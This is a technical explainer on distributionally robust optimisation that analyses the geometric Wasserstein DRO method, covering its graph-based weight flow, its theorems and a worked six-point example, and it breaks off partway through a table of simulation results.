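# Distributionally robust training with nearest-neighbour ambiguity sets over learned embeddings

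## Worst-case training and the case for using neighbours

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) fits a model so that it still performs acceptably when new data differ from its training data. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training set, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is. This works well if future data have the same proportions as past data, but less well for a medical model that moves to a hospital with older patients, or for a classifier whose errors fall mostly on a group that makes up two per cent of the training set, because errors on so small a group barely change the average. In DRO, the modeller chooses a family of distributions around the training data and picks the parameters that minimise the highest average loss across that family.

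Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea of optimizing for the worst case over a set of distributions to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Early work used sets containing every distribution with given moments. Because very different distributions can share the same moments, such a set always includes implausible distributions that ample data would rule out. In the 2010s researchers turned to balls of adjustable size around a reference distribution, and most machine-learning work now uses them.

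### The minimax problem

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\ell(\theta, z)$ for its loss on an example $z$, which consists of an input and a label. The reference or nominal distribution $\hat P$ usually puts weight $1/n$ on each of the $n$ training points. The ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$, which some papers call the uncertainty set, contains every distribution $Q$ within a radius $r$ of $\hat P$ under some measure of discrepancy $D$. DRO then solves

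$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta, z)], \qquad \mathcal{P} = \{Q : D(Q, \hat P) \le r\}.$$

With $r = 0$ the set contains only $\hat P$ and the problem is ERM again.

If the test distribution lies in $\mathcal{P}$, the expected loss on it cannot exceed the maximum over $\mathcal{P}$, and the modeller knows an upper bound on that maximum if the inner problem has been solved. There is no guarantee for test distributions outside $\mathcal{P}$, so the value of the method depends almost entirely on the choice of $D$ and $r$. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, ask for a set rich enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, yet small enough to exclude pathological distributions that would make the solution too cautious.

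### Reweighting points and moving points

An f-divergence measures how much $Q$ reweights $\hat P$. It is defined as $D_f(Q, \hat P) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[f(dQ/d\hat P)]$, where $f$ is convex and $f(1) = 0$. Taking $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence. The KL or chi-squared ball around a training sample of size $n$ is a set of weight vectors $(p_1, \dots, p_n)$ whose entries sum to one and are each not too far from $1/n$.

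The worst-case weights have a simple form. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, derive them for groups of points, and single points are the case of groups of size one. For KL,

$$p_i \propto \exp(\ell_i / \gamma),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on point $i$ and the constant $\gamma$ takes whatever value uses up the radius. With $\gamma = 1$, a point whose loss is 3 higher than another's gets about twenty times the weight. For chi-squared, and provided no weight would turn negative, the extra weight on a point is proportional to the gap between its loss and the average loss.

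Neither formula contains a distance between points, so two training photographs with a loss of 3 receive the same weight, even if one sits among hundreds of similar photographs that the model also gets wrong and the other is a lone picture with the wrong label. The ball also contains only reweightings of the sample. If the true distribution is continuous, it gives zero probability to any single point, so a KL ball around the sample contains the true distribution with probability zero, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out. Some other f-divergences would formally permit mass outside the sample, but Kuhn and colleagues note that DRO researchers often add a restriction to forbid it. This limit matters little when only the proportions of existing groups change (a sub-population shift), but a great deal when new data look unlike anything in the sample (a support shift).

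The Wasserstein distance does use distances between points. Kuhn and colleagues describe it with two piles of sand: a transport plan lists how much sand goes from each place in one pile to each place in the other, every move has a cost, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan. In symbols, with $d$ a distance between examples,

$$W(Q, \hat P) = \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z, \hat z) \sim \pi}\,[d(z, \hat z)],$$

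where $\pi$ ranges over the joint distributions whose two marginals are $Q$ and $\hat P$. A ball under this distance contains continuous distributions as well as discrete ones, which opens the way to a real statistical guarantee. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that, if the tails of the true distribution decay fast enough, a suitable radius makes the ball contain the truth with any confidence the modeller asks for, and the worst-case loss is then an upper bound on the loss out of sample.

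The guarantee requires a lot of data in high dimension. For data with $m > 2$ coordinates, the required radius eventually shrinks only like $N^{-1/m}$ in the number of samples $N$. Halving it takes $2^m$ times as much data, which is about a thousand times as much for ten coordinates and infeasible for an image with hundreds of pixels. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call the radius over-conservative in practice and recommend setting it by cross-validation or bootstrapping, which sacrifices the formal guarantee.

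A Wasserstein ball also allows small amounts of mass to move anywhere. In one of their examples, all the data lie at 0 on a line and the loss is squared error. Moving a fraction $\varepsilon/\rho$ of the mass to a distance $\rho$ gives a distribution at Wasserstein distance exactly $\varepsilon$, however large $\rho$ is. With a radius of 0.1, the ball contains a distribution with one thousandth of its mass at 100, where the loss is 10,000, which adds 10 to the expected loss. Moving a smaller fraction to 1,000 adds 100 at the same radius, and since the distance can grow without limit, there is no finite worst case. If the loss has bounded slope, the worst case exceeds the ordinary average by at most the radius times the steepest slope. For logistic regression, Kuhn and colleagues report that this bound is exact, so Wasserstein DRO amounts to ordinary training plus a familiar kind of penalty.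 But even with such a loss, the ball still contains many distributions with mass where no data ever occur.

Choosing an ambiguity set is harder for neural networks, because the exact reformulations of Wasserstein DRO rely on convexity assumptions that deep learning typically violates. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, argue that the relaxations usually used instead admit many distributions inconsistent with the nominal one, while f-divergence balls contain only distributions supported on the training data. They propose searching over distributions that a generative model can produce.

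### When the worst case is too bad to be useful

Over-pessimism is poor performance caused by an ambiguity set so large that its worst case is unrealistic. Intuitively, training a model for data that could never occur makes it perform badly on data that could. Surprisingly, Hu and colleagues proved that in classification, under some important conditions, worst-case training over an f-divergence ball produces a classifier fitted to the training distribution.

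Their argument starts from the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The worst case moves weight from correctly classified points to misclassified ones. It makes no difference which points are wrong, because the weights depend on losses alone, so the worst-case error is a function of the overall error rate $e$ and nothing else. For a chi-squared ball of radius $\delta$ the function is

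$$e + \sqrt{\delta\, e(1-e)}$$

until it reaches 1. With $\delta = 0.5$, an error rate of 10 per cent becomes about 31 per cent and an error rate of 20 per cent becomes about 48. The function only ever rises with $e$, so ranking classifiers by worst-case error gives the same order as ranking them by plain error. The condition is that the worst-case error stays below 1. Past that point (an error rate of two thirds in this example) the ball is wide enough to put all the weight on mistakes, and every classifier scores the same. Below it, a classifier with 5 per cent errors scores about 20 per cent whether its errors are scattered evenly or fall entirely on one minority group. The second case is what many people want DRO to catch, and this criterion has no way of registering it.

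The 0-1 loss has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues extend the result to standard substitutes in two settings. In the first, the model can represent any function and the learner knows the true distribution. At least one DRO solution then makes the same predictions as the best possible classifier for the training distribution. The second setting has finite data, a limited model and a single real-valued output, as in binary classification. There, any stationary point of DRO training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, whose slope is the original slope multiplied by a factor that never falls as the loss grows. Under a mild condition, which always holds for KL, this steeper loss is still a valid substitute for the 0-1 loss, so DRO has the same goal as ERM but gives outliers more influence.

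This result does not imply that DRO and ERM return the same classifier. With a limited model and a finite sample, they often return different ones, and the steeper loss may trade errors off differently. The result also doesn't carry over to regression when training and testing use the same loss. In that setting, DRO can provide real robustness, but it is also sensitive to outliers.

The experiments support the argument reasonably well. Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on eight datasets, using a KL ball for DRO, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. DRO had a higher mean test error than ERM on all eight, though only slightly on some. They then scored the same classifiers under a worst-case change in class proportions, in which all examples of a class share one weight. DRO did better than ERM on two datasets, tied on one and did worse on five. On satimage, the worst-case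 error was 39.5 per cent with ERM and 47.9 per cent with DRO.

They blame the mismatch between training loss and test loss, and the lack of any link between the weights on different points. To link the weights, they have the user sort the data into groups, by class or by where and when the data were collected, and allow only the proportions of the groups to change in the worst case. On a letter-recognition dataset, this cut the worst-case error over classes from ERM's 36.6 per cent to 22.5, while ordinary error rose from 14.3 to 19.3. Some gain was to be expected, since the method trains for the same shift that the score measures, and there was no gain on satimage. Still, the comparison suggests that the unlinked weights are a large part of the problem.

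Someone has to supply the groups, and they can be useless for training a large neural network. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* reports that a network that fits its training data perfectly already has vanishing loss on the worst group, and that its failures on some groups appear only on new data. Every method that only reweights training points has the same problem, because any weighted average of near-zero losses is also near zero.

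Liu, Wu and colleagues argue in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry* that both standard balls leave out the shape of the data. They observe that the chi-squared ball penalises shifting weight between two samples equally whether they are near or far, so weight piles up on noisy points. In a Wasserstein ball based on straight-line distance, mass takes the shortest route through space and ends up where there are no data.

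### Neighbours and the shape of data

The distance between two photographs can be computed from their raw pixels, but a small sideways shift of the camera can change nearly every pixel. It can also be computed from their embeddings. An embedding is the vector, often with hundreds of entries, that a trained encoder assigns to an input. The encoder is usually a neural network. With a suitable encoder, photographs of dogs have embeddings that are close together, whatever the background.

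A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) graph joins each point to the $k$ points closest to it. The builder chooses $k$ and the distance measure, commonly Euclidean distance or the angle between vectors. Edges may also carry weights. *Incorporating Fairness in Neighborhood Graphs for Fair Spectral Clustering* (2025) gives the Gaussian kernel as the usual choice. In its standard form, the weight is $\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, which is close to 1 for near neighbours and falls towards 0 as the distance $d_{ij}$ grows, at a rate set by $\sigma$. The conversion from distance to similarity is easy to leave out. *HDLouvain* (2026), which describes a method for clustering peptide spectra, includes it on the ground that nobody could reproduce the graph without it.

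The nearest-neighbour relation is not always mutual. Suppose three points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3, and let $k = 1$. The points at 0 and 1 are each other's nearest neighbours. The point at 3 also has the point at 1 as its nearest neighbour, but is not the nearest neighbour of either point. An undirected graph needs a rule for such one-way links, and *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) describes two. The union graph keeps an edge if either point is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours, which here joins all three points in a chain. The mutual graph keeps an edge only if each point is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours, which leaves the point at 3 isolated. In general, as *Laplacian Matrix for Dimensionality Reduction and Clustering* (2019) notes, every point has at least $k$ neighbours in the union graph and at most $k$ in the mutual graph.

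This difference affects anything passed along the edges. In the peptide data, a "hub" spectrum often had a spectrum from a small, tight cluster among its nearest neighbours, but was not among that spectrum's own nearest neighbours. According to *HDLouvain*, the mutual rule would have dropped those edges and broken the clusters up. The meaning of "symmetric" also varies between papers. *Improved spectral convergence rates for graph Laplacians on epsilon-graphs and k-NN graphs* (2019) uses it for the union graph, while *Incorporating Fairness in Neighborhood Graphs for Fair Spectral Clustering* uses it for the mutual graph.

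A manifold is a smooth surface that looks flat from close up, as the Earth does to someone standing on it. The manifold assumption is the assumption that high-dimensional data lie on or near such a surface, whose dimension is much lower than that of the surrounding space. For example, each photograph of a teapot on a turntable has thousands of pixels, but the turntable's angle determines all of them, so the pictures trace a closed loop through pixel space as the teapot turns. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data near a point. It is one for the teapot pictures, or two if a lamp above the table also moves up and down.

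Geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path between two points that stays on the manifold. On a circle of radius 1, opposite points are 2 apart in a straight line but about 3.14 apart along the curve. The straight line passes through the centre, where there are no data. For the teapot, the halfway point on the straight line between the front and back views is a double exposure, which no camera position would produce. A Wasserstein ball built on pixel distance can contain pictures like that. The path along the manifold goes from front to back through the side view. A k-NN graph can approximate such paths from data alone by adding up short hops between neighbours, provided that the sample is dense enough and no edge jumps across a gap.

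### Letting the worst case follow the links

Liu and colleagues propose to build the ambiguity set on this graph. The worst case is still a set of weights on training points, but weight can move only between neighbours, and moving it is penalised. Weight from a distant part of the data can reach a point only through the points in between. The worst case should then put more weight on whole regions where the model does badly and less on scattered bad labels, without anyone having to specify the groups beforehand.

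The protection against noise is partial. In a union graph every point has at least $k$ links, so a mislabelled example can still take weight from its immediate neighbours. A set that only reweights the sample also excludes the true distribution if that distribution is continuous, just as the KL ball does, and it does not protect against a support shift unless the method adds new points. The benefit of the restriction is a smaller family of worst cases. This family keeps the right distributions only if neighbouring points gain and lose weight together when real data shift, and if the chosen distance picks out the right neighbours.

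## Letting probability flow only between neighbours

To turn the rule that weight may move only along the edges of a graph into an ambiguity set, the modeller also has to specify how much each move counts towards a total, which the radius limits. Liu and colleagues take this measure from the theory of optimal transport on graphs in their method, geometric Wasserstein DRO (GDRO), which they presented at NeurIPS in 2022.

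### The price of moving weight

Think of the graph as a set of tanks joined by pipes. Tank $i$ is a training point and holds weight $p_i$, and the weights sum to one. Each edge is a pipe, and a velocity $v_{ij}$ gives the speed and direction of the flow in it. A positive $v_{ij}$ means that weight is flowing from $j$ into $i$, and $v_{ji} = -v_{ij}$. The flux, which is the amount passing through per unit of time, is the velocity times a cross-section $\kappa_{ij}$, with a factor for the edge's own weight $w_{ij}$. A point's weight changes by the sum of its fluxes:

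$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = \sum_{j \sim i} \sqrt{w_{ij}}\; v_{ij}\, \kappa_{ij}(p),$$

where $j \sim i$ means that an edge joins $j$ to $i$.

The cross-section depends on how much weight sits at the two ends. Chow, Li and Zhou (2017), in *Entropy dissipation of Fokker-Planck equations on graphs*, use the average of $p_i$ and $p_j$ to keep the exposition simple. With the average, the pipe between an empty tank and a full one is still open, so the loss differences could pull weight out of a point that has none left. Liu and colleagues therefore use upwind interpolation, in which the cross-section is the weight at the end the flow comes from:

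$$\kappa_{ij}(p) = \begin{cases} p_j & \text{if } v_{ij} > 0,\\ p_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

As a point empties, the flow out of it dries up, and its weight never reaches zero.

The discrete geometric Wasserstein distance between two weightings $p^0$ and $p^1$ is the least energy needed to turn one into the other in one unit of time:

$$GW^2(p^0, p^1) = \inf_{v} \int_0^1 \sum_{\text{edges}} \kappa_{ij}(p)\, v_{ij}^2\; dt .$$

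The infimum runs over all velocities that carry $p^0$ to $p^1$, and the sum counts each edge once. The integrand is a mass times a squared speed, so Liu and colleagues describe the integral as a total kinetic energy.

For two points joined by one edge of weight 1, the infimum has the closed form $4(\sqrt{a} - \sqrt{b})^2$, where the weight at one point falls from $a$ to $b$ and the weight at the other rises by the same amount. If the points start with equal weights, moving a quarter of the total across gives 0.172. Moving it back gives only 0.101, because weight moves more easily out of a point that holds more of it, and the return trip starts from a point that holds three quarters of the total. The upwind "distance" is therefore not symmetric. *Nonlocal-interaction equation on graphs* (2019) calls such a quantity a quasi-metric and shows that it gives the space of weightings a Finsler geometry,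 in which the length of a small step may depend on its direction. The asymmetry matters little in DRO, because the ball is always measured outwards from the training distribution.

The penalty for moving probability also differs from the Wasserstein penalty, which is mass times distance. Moving a small amount $m$ across one edge incurs a penalty of about $m^2 / (w_{ij}\kappa_{ij})$. Because this is quadratic in $m$, splitting $m$ evenly across two equal edges halves the total penalty, so adding probability to regions with many links to the rest of the data incurs a low penalty.

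Moving probability along a heavier edge also adds less to the transport distance in this formula, so edge weights have to fall as the distance between points grows. *Entropy dissipation semi-discretization schemes for Fokker-Planck equations* (Chow, Dieci and colleagues, 2016) uses a weight of $1/\Delta x^2$ on a regular grid with spacing $\Delta x$. Liu and colleagues remark that GDRO on a fully connected graph would resemble Wasserstein DRO restricted to the sample if each edge's weight were the distance between its ends. Under their own definition, those weights would make long moves add little to the transport distance, and the remark seems to hold only if the weight is something like the inverse square of the distance.

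### The objective and its entropy term

GDRO chooses the parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{p:\ GW^2(\hat P, p) \le \epsilon}\ R(\theta, p), \qquad R(\theta, p) = \sum_i p_i\, \ell_i(\theta) - \beta \sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

The first part of $R$ is the weighted loss. The second is $\beta$ times the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are all equal. Liu and colleagues add this term with a small $\beta$ to avoid singular cases and to make the optimisation converge. The sum $\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ equals the KL divergence from equal weights minus the constant $\log n$, so the inner problem is a KL-penalised reweighting confined to a ball on the graph. If $\beta$ is very large, the penalty outweighs any increase in the weighted loss and the weights stay equal. Liu and colleagues prove in their appendix that the objective then becomes ERM.

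### Deriving the weight update

There is no formula for the geometric Wasserstein distance on a general graph, so Liu and colleagues give up on solving the problem for a radius fixed in advance. They start from equal weights and climb $R$ in small steps, each of which maximises

$$R(\theta, p) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\, GW^2(p(t), p)$$

over $p$. As $\tau$ shrinks to zero the steps trace out a gradient flow, which is the path of steepest ascent when the geometric Wasserstein distance measures steepness.

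For small $\tau$ the maximisation can be done one edge at a time. Let $g_i = \ell_i - \beta \log p_i - \beta$, the derivative of $R$ with respect to $p_i$. Flowing for a time $\tau$ raises $R$ by about $\tau \sum \sqrt{w_{ij}}\,\kappa_{ij} v_{ij}(g_i - g_j)$ and covers a squared distance of about $\tau^2 \sum \kappa_{ij} v_{ij}^2$. After division by $2\tau$, each edge contributes

$$\tau\, \kappa_{ij} \left[ \sqrt{w_{ij}}\; v_{ij}\,(g_i - g_j) - \tfrac{1}{2} v_{ij}^2 \right],$$

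which is largest at $v_{ij} = \sqrt{w_{ij}}\,(g_i - g_j)$. Substituting this velocity into the balance equation gives the paper's equation 5:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = \sum_{j \sim i} w_{ij}\,\kappa_{ij}\,(\ell_i - \ell_j) \;+\; \beta \sum_{j \sim i} w_{ij}\,\kappa_{ij}\,(\log p_j - \log p_i).$$

The loss term carries weight towards whichever neighbour has the higher loss. The entropy term carries it from heavier points to lighter ones.

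This is a graph version of the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes a cloud of particles that both drift in a force field and diffuse. Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto showed that the ordinary equation is a gradient flow under the Wasserstein distance, as *Fokker-Planck equations on discrete infinite graphs* (2025) recounts. Chow, Dieci and colleagues derived the upwind graph version to solve the equation numerically. In their setting, particles move toward lower potential, and GDRO uses the negative of the loss as that potential.

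A computer has to take steps of finite size. Equation 6 is the simplest scheme, the forward Euler method:

$$p_i(t + \alpha) = p_i(t) + \alpha\, \frac{dp_i}{dt}.$$

The weights still sum to one after each step, since any weight a point loses goes to its neighbours. They stay positive only if the step size $\alpha$ is small enough. Upwinding guarantees positive weights for the continuous flow, but a large Euler step can make them negative. Chow and colleagues prove in the 2016 paper that a safe step size exists, and their practical rule uses a smaller step when the best-connected point has more links or the potential is larger.

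Liu and colleagues write the step with an extra factor of $1/n$ in their appendix. The path is the same, but each step covers only $1/n$ as much time, so a number of steps tuned for one version is wrong for the other.

### The algorithm, and what replaces the radius

Algorithm 1 in the paper of Liu and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Build a k-NN graph from the training data, give every point weight $1/n$ and initialise the model.
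2. At the current parameters, compute every point's loss and run the flow for $T$ time steps to get weights $p^T$.
3. Take one gradient step on the weighted loss $\sum_i p_i^T \ell_i(\theta)$, and go back to 2.

The user sets the stopping time $T$ instead of a radius. The radius is then the distance the flow has covered by time $T$, which depends on the model. With $\beta = 0$, doubling every loss has the same effect as doubling $T$. As the losses fall during training, the flow therefore covers less distance in the same time $T$, and if a network fits every training point almost perfectly, the weights on those points hardly change.

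The pseudocode sets the weights equal only once, before the loop. But the theory defines the radius relative to the training distribution, so the flow must restart from equal weights in every round. If an implementation carried the weights over, the total flow time would grow each round and far exceed $T$.

The flow takes little computation because each point exchanges messages only with its neighbours. Liu and colleagues run it with a graph neural network library and report that the computation required grows linearly with the sample size.

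### Six points and one step

A small example with six points shows what the flow does. Points 1, 2 and 3 belong to the majority and each have a loss of 0.2. Points 4 and 5 belong to a minority that the model fits badly, and each have a loss of 1. Point 6 has the wrong label and a loss of 3. The edges are 1–2, 2–3, 1–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 1–6, each of weight 1, so the majority forms a triangle, the minority connects to it at point 3, and the mislabelled point connects to it at point 1. Every point starts with weight 1/6.

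When the weights are equal, the logarithms cancel and the flow depends only on loss differences across edges. The losses differ across only two edges. On edge 1–6 the difference is 2.8, so weight flows into point 6 at a rate of 2.8/6, and a step of size 0.1 moves 0.047, raising the point's weight to 0.213. On edge 3–4 the difference is 0.8, so the same step moves 0.013 into point 4 and raises the minority's weight to 0.347.

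A fair comparison with a KL ball requires a reweighting with the same KL divergence from equal weights. That divergence is 0.0143 for the flow's new weights and for weights proportional to $\exp(0.16\,\ell_i)$. The exponential weights give the mislabelled point 0.229 and the minority 0.332, which is slightly less than the minority started with. Under KL reweighting, a point gains weight only if its loss is above the weighted average, and the mislabelled point pulls that average above 1.

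The gap widens as the flow continues. The table shows the result of ten steps with $\beta = 0$ next to the KL reweighting with the same relative entropy (0.257).

| | Mislabelled point 6 | Minority points 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Graph flow, one step | 0.213 | 0.347 |
| KL, same relative entropy | 0.229 | 0.332 |
| Graph flow, ten steps | 0.327 | 0.428 |
| KL, same relative entropy | 0.466 | 0.278 |

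Without the entropy term, point 6 can never hold more than a third of the weight. It can drain point 1, but no weight flows from points 2 and 3 to point 1 because all three have the same loss. Too large an Euler step can also make a weight negative. In this example, a step of 0.4 would leave point 1 with a weight of −0.02.

Much of this protection comes from the mislabelled point having only one edge. If edges join it to all three majority points, one step of 0.1 raises its weight to 0.307, against 0.317 for a KL reweighting of equal relative entropy. The minority still gets more weight on the graph (0.347 against 0.319), but the graph offers almost no protection against the bad label. A union k-NN graph with $k$ of three or more is closer to this case.

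The general formula for a first step from equal weights explains why. With edges of weight 1, the weight of point $i$ changes by

$$\frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{j \sim i} (\ell_i - \ell_j),$$

which is $\alpha/n$ times the number of its links times the gap between its own loss and the average loss of its neighbours. A point gains at first only if it does worse than the points around it. Point 5 gains nothing, because its only neighbour has the same loss, and all the minority's new weight arrives at point 4, on the edge of the region. The entropy term then has to spread it inwards. A mislabelled point surrounded by well-fitted ones has about as large a gap as any point can have. So the first moments of the flow favour noise, and what holds the noise back is that its few neighbours soon run out of weight to give.

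On a fully connected graph, the same formula reduces to $\alpha(\ell_i - \bar\ell)$, where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss over the whole sample. This is the worst-case reweighting for a chi-squared ball. Adding edges therefore makes GDRO more like the methods it was meant to improve on, which ignore the data's geometry.

### Weight cannot leave a connected component

A connected component is a set of points in the graph that are linked to one another, directly or through other points, and to nothing outside the set. Flux only moves weight from one end of an edge to the other, and no edge joins two components, so the total weight of each component stays constant. This follows from the balance equation alone, so it holds for any losses, $\beta$ and $T$.

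Removing edge 3–4 from the example fixes the joint weight of points 4 and 5 at 1/3, so the minority can no longer gain weight. Weight still flows to the mislabelled point 6 as before. A larger radius would not help, because no velocity can carry equal weights to a distribution with different component totals, so such a distribution lies outside the ball for every $\epsilon$.

Liu and colleagues do not list connectedness among their assumptions, but Chow, Li and Zhou use it repeatedly in their proofs. Connectedness matters most for the groups that DRO is supposed to help. A k-NN graph with small $k$ is more likely to leave a minority in its own component the more cleanly the chosen distance separates that minority from everyone else. The flow can then shift weight within the minority but cannot raise the minority's total weight.

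One of the paper's simulations fits this account. A misleading feature rises with the outcome in the majority group and falls as the outcome rises in the minority group, so the groups cross where the outcome is near zero. Liu and colleagues say that GDRO raises the weights of points in the minority. If the minority's total weight rose, some edges must have joined it to the majority, and the obvious place for them is where the groups cross. Liu and colleagues also report that at $k = 100$ the groups start to merge on the graph and GDRO can no longer distinguish them. The user therefore needs a $k$ large enough to link the groups but small enough to keep them distinct, and such a value may not exist. A milder problem at low $k$ is that sparse graphs slow the flow, as Liu and colleagues note.

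### Where the flow ends

Suppose the graph is connected and $\beta$ is above zero. The flow comes to rest when the velocity on every edge is zero, which means that $\ell_i - \beta \log p_i$ has the same value at both ends of every edge. Since a path of edges joins any two points, it has the same value everywhere, and therefore

$$p_i \propto \exp(\ell_i / \beta).$$

These weights do not depend on the graph's edges, as long as the graph is connected. For the same model and data, the flow would end at the same weights whether the graph was built from pixels or from embeddings. They are also the worst-case weights for KL, with $\beta$ in place of the constant that sets the radius.

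Physicists call this the Gibbs distribution. *Convergence to global equilibrium for Fokker-Planck equations on a graph and Talagrand-type inequalities* (2014) reports that it is the only stationary distribution of two Fokker–Planck equations on a graph, which descend the same free energy under different metrics. In GDRO the free energy is $-R$, so descending it means increasing $R$. Chow and colleagues show in the 2016 paper that the upwind flow GDRO uses converges to the Gibbs distribution at an exponential rate from every starting point with positive weights.

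So in GDRO the graph influences the result only because the flow stops early. Liu and colleagues come close to this conclusion in Theorem 3.4, where they state that GDRO with an unlimited radius and a fully connected graph is equivalent to DRO with a KL ball. But the proof in their appendix drops the constraint and maximises over all positive weightings. It doesn't use the graph's edges, so the theorem also holds for a chain of points or any other connected graph.

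In the six-point example, the flow ends with most of the weight on the mislabelled point. With $\beta = 1$, that point finishes with 0.688 of the weight and the minority with 0.186, about half of what it started with. With $\beta = 0.1$, the mislabelled point finishes with all but a few billionths. Past some point, running the flow longer moves the weight the minority had gained to the mislabelled point, so it does not make the model more robust.

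How soon that happens depends heavily on $\beta$. To get from the minority to point 6, weight must first pass from point 4 to point 3, against a loss difference of 0.8. The entropy term can move it only when $\beta \log(p_4/p_3)$ exceeds 0.8. With $\beta = 1$, the weight at point 4 needs to be just over twice that at point 3, so weight starts leaving the minority early. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio must be nearly 3,000, so the minority can keep its added weight for a long time. A small $\beta$ therefore makes the final state worse, but training approaches it much more slowly, so the user has a wider range of workable stopping times.

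### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 3.1 shows that, for a single step of size $\tau$, the weights that maximise the penalised objective also maximise $R$ over a small ball around the current weights, whose radius is the distance the step covers. (The printed statement equates the two maximum values, which differ by the penalty, but the proof establishes that the same weights solve both problems.) Each step's ball is centred on the weights reached so far, so a series of steps does not necessarily maximise $R$ over one large ball around the training distribution.

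Theorem 3.3 covers the outer loop, which updates the model's parameters $\theta$. Under smoothness assumptions, the average squared gradient over $K$ updates falls roughly like $1/\sqrt{K}$ down to a floor that further training does not lower. The floor is proportional to $\gamma$, a bound on the squared difference between the flow's weights and the true worst-case weights. The theorem assumes that the gradient of $R$ with respect to the weights changes smoothly, but the proof requires smoothness of the gradient with respect to $\theta$, so the printed assumption needs some repair. As usual for neural networks, a small gradient does not mean that the model is optimal. The objective is also unusual because its radius, the distance the flow has covered by time $T$, changes with $\theta$.

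Theorem 3.2 is the one that compares the flow with the problem it stands in for. Let $p^t$ be the weights after time $t$, and let $p^*$ be the true worst case among all weightings no further from $\hat P$ than $p^t$ is. Then

$$\frac{R(p^*) - R(p^t)}{R(p^*) - R(\hat P)} < e^{-Ct}$$

for some constant $C > 0$. The left side is the share of the possible gain that the flow has missed. Liu and colleagues present this as an exponentially vanishing error, and for long runs it is. But on a long run the graph no longer matters. The useful stopping times are short ones, and as $t$ goes to zero the right side goes to 1. The flow never lowers $R$, so a missed share of at most 1 is true of any stopping time without a theorem.

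The bound could still be informative at moderate $t$ if $C$ were large. Liu and colleagues say only that $C$ depends on the losses, $\beta$ and $n$, and take its existence from the main theorem of Chow and colleagues' 2017 paper, which gives an explicit formula. One factor is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the edges. This eigenvalue is small when a few edges hold the graph together and zero when the graph is disconnected, so $C$ also depends on the graph. Another factor, a lower limit on the weights during the flow, shrinks exponentially with the number of points.

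For the six-point example with $\beta = 1$, these two factors and the curvature of the entropy term keep $C$ below $10^{-7}$, even after subtracting a constant from all the losses to make the formula as favourable as possible. The remaining factor lowers it further. At $t = 0.1$, the theorem therefore guarantees less than a hundred-millionth of the possible gain. The proof in Liu and colleagues' appendix contains a sharper inequality, which multiplies the guaranteed share by the ratio of the gain available without any ball to the gain available within it, about five here. With thousands of training points, $C$ would be far smaller.

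The formula is for cross-sections that vary smoothly with the weights, such as the average, so it does not strictly apply to the upwind rule, which jumps when the flow changes direction. The 2016 paper covers the upwind rule but gives an explicit rate only near the end state.

The constant is a worst-case guarantee, and the flow in the example moves far faster, so none of this means that the flow is slow or inaccurate. Close to the starting point, the largest gain within a small radius is the radius times the steepest slope, and the flow is constructed to move in the steepest direction. The missed share therefore tends to zero as $t$ does, unless the starting weights are already at rest. The algorithm is nearly exact at both the very beginning and the very end, though Theorem 3.2 describes only the end.

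Being nearly exact means that the weights are close to the worst case in the ball they have reached. But whether that ball contains the shifts that will occur depends on the graph and on $T$, and Theorem 3.2 does not establish how to choose either.

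## How the neighbour-flow method performed in experiments

Liu and colleagues tested GDRO on three simulated datasets and four real ones. They compared it with ERM, Wasserstein DRO, and DRO with KL and chi-squared balls around the sample (KL-DRO and chi-squared DRO).

The experiments used a two-stage version of Algorithm 1 rather than the algorithm as printed. The paper reports that this version was good enough and cites Just Train Twice, which trains an ordinary model, finds the examples it gets wrong and trains a second model with extra weight on those. For GDRO, this presumably means running the flow once on the first model's losses and training a second model with the resulting weights. The flow then can't stall as the losses fall, but the convergence theorem covers the alternating algorithm, not the two-stage version.

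### A minority of five per cent

The main simulation is the regression with a misleading feature from the previous section. It has ten input features. Five stable features, $S$, determine the outcome $Y$ apart from noise and a small interaction term, and four are irrelevant. The misleading feature, $V$, follows $Y$ in the majority group and $-Y$ in the minority. The sign of a parameter $r$ sets the direction of this link, and its size sets how tight it is. Of the 10,000 training points, 95 per cent have $r = 1.9$ and 5 per cent have $r = -1.3$. The six test sets have values of $r$ from $-1.5$ to $-3.0$, so $V$ follows $-Y$ as in the minority, but more tightly. Every method fits a linear model.

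The table shows root-mean-square errors. The parameter error is the distance between the fitted coefficients and the true ones. The last column comes from a second run, in which 20 training points have wrong labels.

| | Majority | Minority | Mean of six test sets | Parameter error | Mean of six test sets, 20 bad labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.339 | 0.876 | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.880 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.339 | 0.877 | 0.877 | 0.424 | 0.882 |
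| Chi-squared DRO | 0.411 | 0.744 | 0.740 | 0.367 | 0.852 |
| KL-DRO | 0.370 | 0.713 | 0.712 | 0.319 | 0.866 |
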